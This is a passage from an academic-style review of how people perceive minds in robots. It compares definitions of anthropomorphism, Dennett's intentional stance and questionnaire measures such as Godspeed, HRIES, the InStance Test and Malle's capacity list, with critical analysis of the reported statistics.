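Some researchers reject the distinction between mind perception and anthropomorphism. In *Anthropomorphism in human–robot interactions*, Kühne and Peter (2023) define anthropomorphism as the attribution of human mental capacities to a robot, namely thinking, feeling, perceiving, desiring and choosing. They take this list from the psychologist Henry Wellman's 1990 account of how people understand minds. They argue that earlier work confused anthropomorphism with its causes and effects. In their account, a robot's shape and movement may lead people to anthropomorphize it, which may then lead them to attribute a personality or moral value to it.

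This definition makes some claims easier to test. If human looks are part of anthropomorphism, then the claim that human-like robots are anthropomorphized more is partly true by definition. This definition treats looks as only a possible cause, so an experiment could show the claim to be false. However, it departs from ordinary usage and from the word's origin in the Greek for "human" and "shape". Under this definition, a driver who sees a grinning face in the front of a car isn't anthropomorphizing it unless they also think it is pleased.

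Even on this definition, the two terms differ slightly, because mind perception also covers perceiving minds in people. How far they overlap for robots depends on what "human mental capacities" means. If it means any capacity that humans have, then crediting a robot with memory is anthropomorphism, and so is crediting a dog with hunger. If it means capacities that only humans have, then most of what people attribute to robots, such as seeing and remembering, is not anthropomorphism. Kühne and Peter include perceiving among these capacities, which suggests the first reading. On that reading, nearly every case of perceiving a mind in a robot is anthropomorphism.

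Koban and Banks reach a similar view for a different reason. They argue that people fall back on human ways of being to make sense of other things, so attributing the qualities of a living being to a robot is anthropomorphism. In their account, these attributions range from very subtle inferences about capacities, which they identify with mind perception, to the explicit decision that the robot has a mind.

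Their argument works for robots but can't cover mind perception in general, since their list of things in which people perceive minds includes human beings. It also rests on an empirical claim about how people reach their judgments. A player who credits NAO with memory because computers store data has reasoned from other machines and may not have used a human template at all. It is also unclear whether the explicit ratings they collected capture anything very subtle.

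The dispute is therefore largely about which definition to adopt:

| Source | Anthropomorphism is attributing or seeing... | Does seeing a human shape count? | Does crediting a robot with pain count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Złotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues | human-like shapes in the environment | Yes | No |
| Epley and colleagues | humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions | Yes | Yes |
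| Bartneck and colleagues | human form, characteristics or behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Kühne and Peter | human mental capacities | No | Yes |

The first row is from *Anthropomorphism* (Złotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015), and the third is from *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009). Anthropomorphism and mind perception are entirely different judgments under the shape definition, although one might cause the other. They are almost the same judgment under Kühne and Peter's definition when the target is a robot.

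Anthropomorphism, as Epley and colleagues define it, overlaps heavily with mind perception, but the two can occur separately. A person can anthropomorphize a robot's face or voice without judging any of its mental capacities. Perceiving a mind without anthropomorphizing is harder, because the person must attribute a capacity that they do not think of as humanlike.

### How far two questionnaires overlap

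If mind perception and anthropomorphism were the same judgment, people's scores on good measures of each should match, apart from random error. Wallkötter and colleagues treat them as separate constructs and measured both in a live study in which 99 people played the Tower of Hanoi with the robot NAO. They measured mind perception by having the players rate NAO on 18 capacities, and anthropomorphism with the Godspeed questionnaire, one of the most popular instruments in human-robot interaction.

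Bartneck and colleagues created Godspeed because robot developers tended to "quickly cook up their own questionnaires", which made their results hard to compare. Respondents place a robot between pairs of opposite words on a five-point scale. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) entry lists 24 pairs in five groups:

| Group | Pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 5 | machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious |
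| Animacy | 6 | dead/alive, inert/interactive |
| Likeability | 5 | unfriendly/friendly, awful/nice |
| Perceived intelligence | 5 | ignorant/knowledgeable, foolish/sensible |
| Perceived safety | 3 | anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm |

In the live study, mind perception scores correlated with Godspeed scores at .527, so the two measures shared about 28 percent of their variance (.527 squared).

That figure is slightly too low, because random error in either questionnaire weakens the correlation between them. Researchers estimate the error from reliability, a number up to 1 that reflects how consistently the items in a questionnaire rise and fall together. The reliabilities were .92 for mind perception and .95 for Godspeed. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of their product:

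.527 ÷ √(.92 × .95) = .527 ÷ .935 ≈ .564

Squaring .564 gives about .32, so the two questionnaires share roughly 32 percent of their variance once random error is removed. If they measured the same thing, the figure would be close to 100 percent. With 99 people, the plausible range is about 15 to 49 percent, so about half the variance is unshared even at the top of that range.

The study also used a third questionnaire to measure moral concern for the robot. Moral concern correlated .601 with Godspeed scores and .405 with mind perception scores. Two measures of the same thing should correlate about equally with moral concern, and if these did, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in fifty. This suggests that mind perception and anthropomorphism differ.

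These numbers suggest that mind perception and anthropomorphism overlap but are not the same, but they are weak evidence about anthropomorphism because Wallkötter and colleagues did not report the anthropomorphism pairs separately. They dropped the safety pairs, whose reliability was only .53, and combined the remaining 21, ten of which concern how likeable or intelligent the robot is. The intelligence pairs could raise the correlation even if players' judgments of how human NAO seemed were unrelated to their judgments of its mind, because knowing things is similar to remembering things. The likeability pairs could also raise it if players who enjoyed the game rated everything about NAO generously. The likeability pairs may also explain the stronger link with moral concern, since people tend to care about what they like.

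Reliability rises with the number of items, so the reliability of .95 doesn't show that the 21 pairs measure one thing. Spatola and colleagues report that Godspeed's anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and intelligence groups correlate with one another at .69 to .89. They conclude that these groups measure the same concept and suspect that the positive and negative wording of the pairs is partly responsible. The HRI Scale Database gives Godspeed's development a score of 23 percent on its guidelines for building a questionnaire.

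Because everyone rated the same robot, the correlation describes differences between people, such as whether players who found NAO more human also saw more mind in it. It can't show whether people see more mind in robots that seem more human. Players also completed both questionnaires on a laptop straight after the game, and a habit of choosing high or low numbers would have affected both scores.

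A stronger study would use several robots and correlate the five anthropomorphism pairs, perhaps without "unconscious/conscious", with agency and experience separately.

### Mind items in anthropomorphism scales

Newer scales divide anthropomorphism into parts, and some of the parts look like mind perception. Spatola and colleagues built the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, or HRIES, by asking 360 people to rate pictures of robots on 37 traits. Each person saw one of 20 robots, from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to Sophia. The researchers kept 16 traits, which fell into four factors:

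- **Sociability:** warm, likeable, trustworthy, friendly
- **Agency:** rational, self-reliant, intelligent, intentional
- **Animacy:** human-like, real, alive, natural
- **Disturbance:** scary, creepy, weird, uncanny

They regard the first three as positively related to anthropomorphism and describe Disturbance as a measure of negative anticipation. In this scale, mind-like traits are therefore part of anthropomorphism, but they belong to a different factor from human-likeness. "Rational" had a loading of .90 on Agency and .03 on Animacy, while "human-like" had a loading of .65 on Animacy and .15 on Agency. The factors can still correlate, so a person who finds a robot intelligent may well find it lifelike too. The four-factor structure also fit the ratings of 235 people who watched a video of NAO.

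The HRIES evidence concerns only agency, since none of the 16 traits is a capacity for pain, hunger or fear. The original 37 traits included "emotional", but it was grouped under Sociability with "warm" and "likeable", which suggests that people took it as a description of the robot's manner. The researchers left it out of the final version.

In *Creating an anthropomorphism questionnaire*, Rehren, Jahn and colleagues criticize most existing questionnaires for concentrating on appearance. Their model keeps appearance, movement and gestures, and adds higher cognition and emotional capabilities. They therefore treat appearance as a dimension of anthropomorphism, whereas Kühne and Peter treat it as a cause.

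A questionnaire by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, the researchers behind the 2007 definition, instead leaves out looks and measures how prone a person is to anthropomorphize. All 15 items in the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) entry concern intentions, free will, emotions, consciousness or having "a mind of its own". Respondents judge, for example, how far the average robot has consciousness and how far the wind has intentions. The database's *IDAQ-CF* (2025) entry, on the children's version, gives a definition that stresses "internal states and capabilities". So researchers who define anthropomorphism broadly may still measure it as mind perception added up across many targets.

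The adult questionnaire includes an item on how far a cheetah experiences emotions. A biologist with good reasons to think that cheetahs feel fear will score as more anthropomorphic on it than someone who has never thought about the question. The item accurately measures perceived mind, but it measures anthropomorphism only if fear is a distinctively human characteristic rather than one humans share with other animals.

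These schemes classify consciousness differently. It is an anthropomorphism item in Godspeed and appears under Agency in the second HRIES study, while in the 2007 survey it fell almost evenly between experience and agency. Two studies that both report "anthropomorphism" scores may therefore have measured quite different judgments, and readers can tell how different only by comparing the items.

### Mindless and mindful anthropomorphism

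Bhatti and Robert distinguish two ways in which people anthropomorphize. Mindless anthropomorphism is a quick response to familiar cues, as when someone thanks a robot because it spoke politely. Mindful anthropomorphism is a deliberate inference, as when someone who can't explain what a robot is doing reasons from what they know about people and decides that the robot is trying to help. "Mindless" and "mindful" describe the person's thinking, not how much mind the robot seems to have.

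Thanking a robot can be mindless anthropomorphism, since it requires no judgment about the robot's capacities. Questionnaires on mind perception require such judgments for each item, so they come closer to mindful anthropomorphism. Someone could easily thank NAO for its advice and then give it the lowest possible rating for feeling pleasure. Bhatti and Robert say they struggled to find studies of human-robot interaction that show when each kind of anthropomorphism occurs.

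Experiments testing whether anthropomorphism involves two processes have produced conflicting results. Złotowski concluded in his thesis, from a study with the robot Robovie R2, that anthropomorphism does not result from two processes and that self-reports could be a suitable way to measure it. The later article *Model of Dual Anthropomorphism* proposes that a fast, intuitive process classifies a thing as humanlike, and that a slower, reflective one may then revise the judgment. Its experiment varied how motivated people were to reflect and how emotional a robot seemed. How socially people treated the robot was related to their implicit anthropomorphism but not to their explicit reports. If that result holds up, a person's politeness toward a robot is a poor guide to how much of a mind they would say it has.

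## How does mind perception differ from the intentional stance?

Someone can always predict a robot's next move by attributing beliefs and desires to it and still say, without contradiction, that it has no mind. This is because, in Dennett's account, people choose among three stances for predicting behavior according to what works.

### Three ways to predict a thing

A chemist who uses the laws of physics to predict what a molecule will do is taking the physical stance. A driver who expects the brake pedal to slow the car, without knowing anything about the atoms in the brakes, is taking the design stance.

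The intentional stance takes more steps than mind perception. Dennett set them out in a passage quoted in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019). The predictor decides to treat a thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor does this without looking inside the thing, then expects it to act on those beliefs to pursue those goals.

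*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) compares a thermostat with a chess computer. Someone could correctly predict that a thermostat will warm the room in the morning by reasoning that it wants to keep the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature fell overnight. But the rule "the heating comes on below 73 degrees" gives the same prediction with less effort. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats is unnecessary, because people can understand them well without doing so.

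Dennett thought that, in practice, only the intentional stance could predict a chess computer's moves. Tracing the current through its circuits or working through its program by hand would take far too long, but an opponent who assumes it knows the rules and wants to win can at least expect it to rescue a threatened queen. NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi is closer to the thermostat, since the design stance works as well as the intentional stance.

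People also switch stances toward the same object. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of a smartphone. Its owner takes the design stance when a beep signals a new message, but may ask the phone "why are you so stupid?" when its voice assistant gives a wrong answer.

### What the stance leaves out

A person can use Dennett's procedure to predict behavior without thinking that the beliefs and desires are real. Thellman and Ziemke describe a cartoon in which Donald Duck angrily chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale for stealing his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger even though they know he has no mental states.

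The intentional stance also uses only some mental states. Philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something, so believing that the ball is in the box, wanting the ball and intending to fetch it are all intentional states. Pain and undirected anxiety are part of folk psychology, people's everyday ideas about minds, but they are not about anything in this way. The chess player needs to know what the computer wants, not whether losing would hurt. The line is not perfectly sharp, because fear is often fear of something, and a player might assume the computer fears losing its queen and predict that it will guard the queen. But assuming that it wants to keep the queen gives the same prediction, so the unpleasantness of fear does not improve the prediction.

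Unlike the intentional stance, mind perception covers the capacity to feel, even though knowing whether a chess computer can feel pain doesn't help predict its moves. People can also judge a mind without predicting anything, as respondents to a 2007 survey did when they compared a frog with a fetus.

Feeling seems to matter most when people decide whether a robot has a mind. Koban and Banks combined data on 967 people from six studies of one humanoid robot. Participants who thought the robot could feel emotions were more likely to say it had a mind, and this link was moderate. Believing it could sense and act was at most weakly linked to saying it had a mind, and believing it had social and moral capacities did not significantly predict this answer. These are correlations, so deciding that the robot has a mind might also lead people to credit it with feelings. Still, if people said a robot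 had a mind whenever attributing beliefs and desires to it helped predict its behavior, sensing and acting should have mattered more.

### Four questions that studies confuse

Thellman and Ziemke argue that research on the intentional stance toward robots has run together four questions:

- The reality question: do robots have minds?
- The belief question: do people think that robots have minds?
- The attribution question: what kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots?
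- The intentional stance question: does ascribing mental states to a robot help people to predict its behavior?

A person can take the intentional stance toward a machine without perceiving a mind in it. For example, a chess player may be sure that a computer has no mind and still predict its moves well by treating it as if it wants to win.

Thellman and Ziemke give three examples of the confusion. In a 2012 brain-imaging experiment, Chaminade and colleagues manipulated what participants believed about the nature of their opponent in a game, and concluded that people did not adopt the intentional stance toward a robot. But beliefs about an opponent's nature do not determine which mental states people ascribe to it. Wiese and colleagues wrote in 2012 that people adopt the stance by deciding whether an agent is capable of having intentions, but Donald Duck's viewers adopt it toward him without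 believing that he is. Wykowska and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it seems very important to know whether an observed entity has a mind. But observers can ascribe goals to an entity without answering that question, which is the reality question.

Most research on mind perception belongs under the attribution question, where Thellman and Ziemke place the 2007 survey. They doubt that direct questions can answer it. Someone asked whether a robot feels pain may think the question is whether it really does, and so answer the belief question instead. Wording also matters. When Fiala and colleagues (2014) let people choose between saying that a robot "identified" or "knew" the location of a box, respondents preferred "identified", which does not attribute a mental state.

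Thellman and Ziemke consider the usefulness of the intentional stance the least studied of the four. To assess it, researchers must record people's predictions and show that these come from particular mental states people ascribed to the robot.

### A false-belief test with a robot

A test of whether people use a robot's beliefs to predict its actions has to give the robot a false belief. If the robot correctly believes that its ball is in the box, a person can predict where it will look by thinking only about the ball. *Theory of Robot Mind* describes such a test for children with and without autism. A robot called Naonao puts its ball in a box, says it will come back for it, and leaves the room. The experimenter asks the child to hide the ball in a bag, then asks where Naonao will look first. The right answer is "in the box", which a child can reach by considering what Naonao knows. The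 experimenter also asks where the ball is now and where it was before, to check that the child has followed and remembers the events.

*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports a series of experiments with 155 people that needed no spoken answers. In a video, an experimenter put a ball into one of two baskets while facing a humanoid robot, drew a curtain in front of the robot, and silently moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. People tend to look at an arm they expect to move, so an eye tracker could record their predictions before the robot acted.

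When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 viewers who looked ahead looked at the arm nearer the ball's old basket, so they expected the robot to act on out-of-date information. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 did so, which is close to chance and suggests that viewers were unsure whether the robot could see through it. Each version had 30 viewers, so more than half made no measurable prediction. In another experiment, the baskets made distinctive sounds, and Thellman and Ziemke concluded that viewers expected the robot to hear the ball move. But they also report that all eight viewers who looked ahead looked at the arm for the old basket, which under their own scoring means the opposite, so one of the two statements is probably a mistake.

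The researchers then gave the robot unusual eyesight, so that it pointed correctly even when the curtain was opaque, or wrongly even when it was transparent. On the first trial, 26 percent of predictions were correct, rising to 64 percent on the second and about 70 percent after that. Reasoning from the robot's beliefs therefore misled most people at first, because they assumed it saw as a human does. In a separate experiment, predictions were correct 63 percent of the time when viewers had read a description of the robot's senses and 44 percent when they had not. In a sample of that size, the difference could be due to chance.

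The intentional stance helps people predict a robot's behavior only if they know what the robot can perceive. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with one robot that detects objects behind walls, another that can't see through glass, and a third with human-like senses. A pedestrian would have to work out separately what each robot knows.

However, viewers could have improved over trials by learning a rule, without thinking about beliefs, because the robot either always pointed to the ball or always pointed to the empty basket.

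A false-belief test also can't show whether a viewer is taking the intentional stance or the design stance. A viewer might predict what the robot will do by reasoning that the curtain blocks its camera, so its program still has the old position stored. This would not have bothered Dennett, who wrote in 1971 that whether we call what we ascribe to a computer "beliefs" or "information complexes" makes no difference to the calculation. His view suits someone who wants to know whether a strategy predicts well, but researchers who want to know whether people think of a robot in mental terms need a different test.

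### The InStance Test

Marchesi and colleagues designed the InStance Test to measure whether people take the intentional stance toward the humanoid robot iCub. The test has 34 scenes, each a sequence of three photographs. For each scene, participants move a slider between a mental explanation and a mechanical one, toward the one they find more plausible. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (2019), a review of research on the stance, reproduces a scene in which iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The mental explanation is that it "thinks it deserves more", and the mechanical one is that it "is counting".

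Scores run from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental). The average for 106 Italian speakers was 40.7, slightly toward the mechanical end, but the averages for individual scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Answers clustered toward the ends of the slider, so people tended to choose one explanation or the other. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. Age, gender and education made no detectable difference.

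Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward iCub, based on an average score that differed significantly from zero. This is weak evidence, because the average would be zero only if every participant chose the fully mechanical answer every time. The variation between scenes is better evidence.

*The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a 2021 revision, kept 12 scenes after testing 353 French speakers. The scenes formed two groups. Those showing iCub with a person averaged about 51, and those showing iCub alone averaged about 31. A second sample of 135 people gave averages of 49 and 28. The earlier study had found no sign that people's presence mattered, but it checked only whether scores for the scenes with people rose and fell together. Its published averages do differ, at about 50 for the 13 scenes that include a person and 35 for the other 21. *The Intentional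 Stance Test-2* suggests that interactions are more complex than solitary actions, and that people simplify them by thinking about goals.

### What the score measures

Participants in the InStance Test explain completed scenes and do not predict what the robot iCub will do next. The score therefore measures whether people attribute mental states to the robot, not whether the intentional stance is useful for predicting its behavior.

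The slider also treats mental and mechanical explanations as opposites. Someone could reasonably think that iCub's arm moved because a motor turned and also because iCub wanted the ball. A score of 50 could mean that both explanations fit, that neither does, or that the person can't decide. The researchers acknowledge in the revision that this is only an assumption.

Some of the sentences are ambiguous. For example, counting coins serves as a mechanical explanation, but it is something that minds do. Marchesi and colleagues had 14 philosophy graduates rate the original sentences from 0 (mechanistic) to 10 (mentalistic), without telling them that the subject was a robot. The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale, and the researchers then rewrote 15 pairs. Other pairs differ in more than their vocabulary. In one scene, the mechanical explanation is that iCub lost its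 balance, while the mental explanation also makes a moral accusation, that iCub tried to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards.

Participants might choose that explanation because it makes a better story. A high score doesn't show that they believe iCub has goals, just as enjoying a cartoon doesn't show that viewers believe Donald Duck is angry. It also doesn't show that they attribute feelings to iCub. The revision paper lists the link between its scores and attributed mental capacities as a subject for future work, but it does compare the scores with ratings of iCub on the HRIES, the questionnaire about how sociable, agentic and lifelike a robot seems. The correlations ranged from .17 to .32, so the two measures shared at most about 10 percent of their variance.

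There is no human baseline either. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it strange to choose mechanical explanations for a person's actions.

### Do the stances conflict?

A humanoid robot looks like something with goals, but people know that it is a machine. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021), in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, proposed that this creates a conflict between the intentional and design stances. If so, interpreting the robot's behavior should take mental effort, which widens the pupils.

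Participants watched iCub apparently playing solitaire on a laptop and occasionally glancing at a second screen. In one session its eyes and head replayed a real person's varied movements, and in the other they repeated a single pattern. After each session, participants completed half of the InStance Test while an eye tracker measured the size of one pupil. Average scores were almost identical after the human-like (43.4) and machine-like (43.8) behavior.

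The main pupil analysis covered only 21 people, nine who leaned toward mechanical explanations and 12 who leaned toward mental ones. The nine had wider pupils when their choice matched the behavior they had just watched, including when they chose a mechanical explanation after machine-like behavior, which should cause no conflict for someone with a mechanical leaning. The pattern among the other 12 was not statistically significant.

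Marchesi and colleagues suggest that participants inclined toward mechanical explanations worked harder to take the robot's behavior into account, and that the others may have a lower need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding thought less. But in the much larger sample reported for the revised test, people with a higher need for cognition gave more mental explanations. With so few participants and an unexpected pattern, the pupil data are weak evidence of a conflict between stances.

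### Ascribing a mental state and believing in it

Thellman and Ziemke's distinction between the belief question and the attribution question depends on what "ascribing" means. Datteri argued in 2025 that researchers seldom define the term, and proposed that to ascribe a mental state to a robot is to believe that the robot has it. Although people can speak figuratively, it is unclear how they could believe something figuratively. On this definition, nobody can ascribe a desire to NAO while doubting that NAO has it, so the two questions become almost the same.

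People who say that NAO wants something without believing it must then be doing something else. Datteri distinguishes several beliefs that might lie behind a sentence such as "NAO believes that this is an apple", borrowing the names from the philosophy of science:

| Type | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | NAO really has this belief. |
| Eliminativism | NAO has no such belief. |
| Reductionism | NAO has no such belief, but something non-mental makes the sentence reasonable, such as an object detector whose output is "apple". |
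| Fictionalism | NAO has this belief within a story or game. |
| Agnosticism | The speaker has no belief either way. |

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision rather than a belief. To explain or predict the behavior of the robot NAO, an instrumentalist accepts that it has a belief, much as a mathematician accepts a premise for a proof. A chess player who plans around what the computer wants can therefore be an instrumentalist and also think, as a reductionist would, that "wants" refers to something in its program.

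The disagreement with Thellman and Ziemke is partly about what "ascribing" a mental state means. Ascription without belief is impossible by definition if ascribing a desire means believing the robot has it, but common if it means using the desire to explain or predict behavior. Both sides accept that people can predict a robot's behavior from mental states they think are unreal. The definition still affects how to interpret data, because by Datteri's standard a high InStance score is not by itself evidence that anyone has ascribed a mental state to iCub.

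It is also an empirical question whether believing that a robot has mental states changes how people predict its behavior. Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that it does. Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a good reason to check.

### Does perceiving a mind trigger the stance?

In *Robots As Intentional Agents*, Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017) connect mind perception and the intentional stance more closely. They argue that people must perceive an individual as having internal states before they infer what that individual intends or feels. People do this by default with other people but may not with a robot, in which case the brain areas they use to understand one another may respond too weakly. Wiese and colleagues therefore recommend designing robots that people perceive as having intentions.

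Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change what participants believe about their partner. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes economic games in which people cooperated less readily when they thought they were playing against a machine. Brain areas associated with social cognition were more active when participants thought they were playing against a person. In another experiment, areas linked to thinking about mental states responded more to a robot avatar when participants believed a person was controlling it than when they believed its actions were preprogrammed. The review assumes that people who believe their partner is human adopt the intentional stance.

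However, participants who think a person is controlling the avatar can also think about that person's feelings and opinion of them. Weaker brain activity in the other group shows that they thought about the machine differently, but they may still have predicted its moves from its goals, as chess players do with a computer they know is a machine.

People who predict a thing's behavior from mental states they deny it has are the hardest case for this view. If taking the stance required a considered judgment that the thing has a mind, the chess player and the cartoon viewer could not take it. Wiese and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't equate mind perception with belief. They say that agents people believe to be mindless can trigger mind perception, and that a human-like face or lifelike movement triggers it automatically. A viewer could therefore perceive a mind in Donald Duck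 while denying that he has one.

This reply changes what "mind perception" means. A fast response to a face is different from the judgment people make when they rate a robot's capacity for pain or planning, so under the new meaning, low ratings could not count against the theory. The reply also doesn't explain the chess player's expectations, since a chess program on a screen may have no face or lifelike movement. The player expects the program to protect its queen because they know the game and assume the program plays to win.

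A logical version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Wanting to win requires the capacity to want, so anyone who sincerely says that a computer wants to win must also credit it with that capacity. Instrumentalists don't have to, because they only assume the desire and the capacity, and can drop both when the game ends. Even for people who are sincere, the argument covers only belief and desire, so it gives no reason to expect that they will also perceive a capacity to feel.

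Perceiving a mind in a robot might still make people quicker to take the intentional stance, or more willing to keep it when a prediction fails. Researchers could test this by having people rate a robot's capacity to think and to feel, then predict its behavior in a false-belief test. If people who rate both capacities near zero predict as accurately as everyone else, the stance does not depend on the judgment that the ratings measure.

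## How is mind perception measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers mostly measure mind perception in robots by asking people to rate a list of capacities. One widely used list is the 18 items from the 2007 survey. Respondents in that survey compared characters in pairs, which doesn't suit a study of one robot. Researchers instead show people a robot and ask how capable it is of each item, for example on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

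### Two scores or one

Gray and colleagues assigned 11 of the items to experience, from hunger and pain to pride and joy, and seven to agency, from memory to self-control. A researcher can average the items within each group, which gives a robot two scores, or average all 18 into one. The single average can hide the difference that matters most for robots. The robots and scores in this table are invented:

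| Invented robot | Agency (7 items) | Experience (11 items) | Average of all 18 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 4.0 | 1.0 | (7 × 4.0 + 11 × 1.0) ÷ 18 ≈ 2.2 |
| Robot pet | 1.0 | 2.9 | (7 × 1.0 + 11 × 2.9) ÷ 18 ≈ 2.2 |

People think the warehouse robot plans well but feels nothing, and that the pet has some feelings but can't plan. A researcher who reported only the last column would conclude that people see the same amount of mind in both.

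The single average also depends on how many items each group has. Averaging the two group scores instead of the 18 items gives the warehouse robot 2.5 and the pet 1.95, so the warehouse robot now appears to have more mind, even though the ratings are the same. In an experiment, opposite changes can cancel out. If a new design raised a robot's agency score by 1.1 points and lowered its experience score by 0.7, the 18-item average would not change.

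Copies of the item list can also contain errors. The HRI Scale Database's entry on the 2007 survey has "emotion recognition" in its summary but "emotion regulation" in its list of items. The original item is emotion recognition. The two abilities are different, since a robot that reads faces could recognize emotions without having any to regulate.

### How good are the questionnaires?

Malle built his 20-item list from 62 items that had appeared at least twice across his own and other researchers' studies. He kept 42 that each clearly belonged to one dimension and used them in his last study, on the capacities people perceive in robots and those they want. He then chose the four strongest items from each of five groups.

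Eight of the items concern affect, four of them positive (such as feeling happy) and four negative (such as feeling pain). Eight more concern moral and social cognition, such as telling right from wrong and understanding others' minds. The last four concern reality interaction, such as seeing and hearing the world. Researchers can report either three scores or five.

One of the reality interaction items is "moving on their own". A robot vacuum cleaner does that, so someone could give it the highest rating on that item without perceiving anything mental. There is no item for hunger, which Malle dropped from one of his studies because it plainly doesn't apply to robots.

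The HRI Scale Database's reviewers applied their guidelines to the 2007 instrument, Malle's list in HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025), and the one-dimensional measure by Tzelios and colleagues in HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025):

| Developers | Scores per target | Reliability reported? | Validity test reported? | Guidelines met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
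| Gray and colleagues | 2 | No | Yes | 69% |
| Malle | 3 or 5 | Yes | No | 85% |
| Tzelios and colleagues | 1 | No | Yes | 62% |

Better-documented measures get higher percentages, so Malle's list is not necessarily the best measure of mind perception just because it scored highest. The validity tests are also weak. Gray and colleagues did not compare their instrument with one that others had already validated, and the reviewers counted a consistent pattern across entities as a validity test for the one-dimensional measure. Because the 2007 survey used paired comparisons, nobody formally validated its individual items. A researcher who turns those items into ratings of a single robot is using a new questionnaire and has to check its reliability and structure.

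In a 2024 critical review, researchers looked for the most valid and reliable questionnaires on whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots. They used COSMIN, a method that health researchers use to assess questionnaires for patients. They went through 501 papers and kept 11, though a paper can be excluded for reasons other than the quality of its questionnaire.

The reviewers concluded that most of the instruments treat the attribution of mental states as one factor in a general tendency to anthropomorphize, as the Godspeed questionnaire does with its "unconscious/conscious" item. They also concluded that researchers do not agree on a definition of mental state attribution or on its dimensions, and that a tendency to anthropomorphize does not by itself imply that someone attributes a mind to robots. There is therefore no standard instrument for measuring whether people see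 a mind in a particular robot.

### From capacities to a verdict

The shortest explicit measure is to ask whether the robot has a mind. In the six studies that Koban and Banks combined, participants answered this question and rated the robot on Malle's 20 items.

All six studies used a Robothespian, a human-sized humanoid with a woman's voice, named Ray. A hidden person controlled it, choosing from a fixed set of responses. Some participants met Ray in person and others watched videos. Depending on the study, they saw it take theory-of-mind tests, joined it in social activities, tasks and games, or judged it as it behaved morally, immorally or ambiguously.

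About half of the 967 participants said Ray had a mind. In five of the six studies, the share ranged from 38 to 56 percent. In the other, the published table shows 70 percent, but the regression results imply about 30 percent, so the table's "yes" and "no" columns are probably swapped.

Koban and Banks used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change as one rating rises and the others stay the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means that each extra rating point doubles the odds. The last column of the table shows each ratio as a probability for someone who starts with a 50% chance of saying yes.

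| Perceived capacity | Pooled odds ratio | Studies with a significant link | Chance of "yes" after one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | 1.76 | 5 of 6 | 64% |
| Reality interaction | 1.40 | 1 of 6 | 58% |
| Moral and social cognition | 1.08 (not significant) | 0 of 6 | 52% |

The odds ratio for affect was above 1.4 in every study. Koban and Banks suggest that people expect robots to sense and act but not to feel, so a robot that seems to feel surprises them and they give its apparent feelings more weight. Participants' average ratings of Ray fit that explanation, at about 5 out of 7 for reality interaction and about 3 for affect.

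The two weaker results need more caution. Reality interaction has only four items, and its reliability ranged from .63 to .78, compared with .89 to .96 for affect. Random measurement error weakens the observed link, so the true one may be somewhat stronger than 1.40. Ratings of moral and social cognition added nothing to the prediction beyond the other two ratings, but people who rated Ray highly on it may still have been more likely to say it had a mind.

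Even together, the three ratings predicted the verdict imperfectly. Given one person who said yes and one who said no, the model would rank the first as more likely to say yes between 65 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the study. In the study with the lowest figure, the ratings did not predict the verdict significantly better than a model without them. The analysis was exploratory and covered a single robot, and Koban and Banks call for a preregistered study to confirm the results.

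People answer other explicit questions quite differently. Half of these participants said that Ray had a mind, but almost none of the Swedish-speaking adults surveyed by Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues attributed genuine thoughts and intentions to today's robots. The Swedish respondents were judging robots in general, could say that they didn't know, and were asked about "genuine" thoughts and intentions. Any of these differences could have lowered the share who said yes.

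A third format is a single graded statement. Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, showed 422 Americans a video of the robot Ray and asked them to rate "Ray has a mind" from 1 to 7. They also rated whether Ray could experience pain, was capable of morality and was trustworthy. All four ratings correlated positively, at .17 to .51, so the mind rating may partly reflect a general impression of the robot.

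Banks used the statement about pain to measure whether people saw Ray as a moral patient, but the 18-item and 20-item lists include pain as a measure of perceived feeling. If one study finds that perceived experience correlates with moral concern and another counts the pain question as moral concern, their agreement comes partly from using the same question to measure both.

### Measures that don't ask directly

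Questionnaires can fail when people don't want to say what they think about a robot's mind or don't know what they think. Implicit measures are meant to avoid both problems.

A 2020 experiment used five tests that psychologists had developed to study how people understand one another. Participants responded to a human or to one of three robots that varied in how human they looked. The tests covered white lies, intentions, facial emotions, vocal emotions, and false beliefs. In a white lie test, someone says something untrue to be polite. Participants who explain the remark by the speaker's wish to be kind have reasoned about a mental state.

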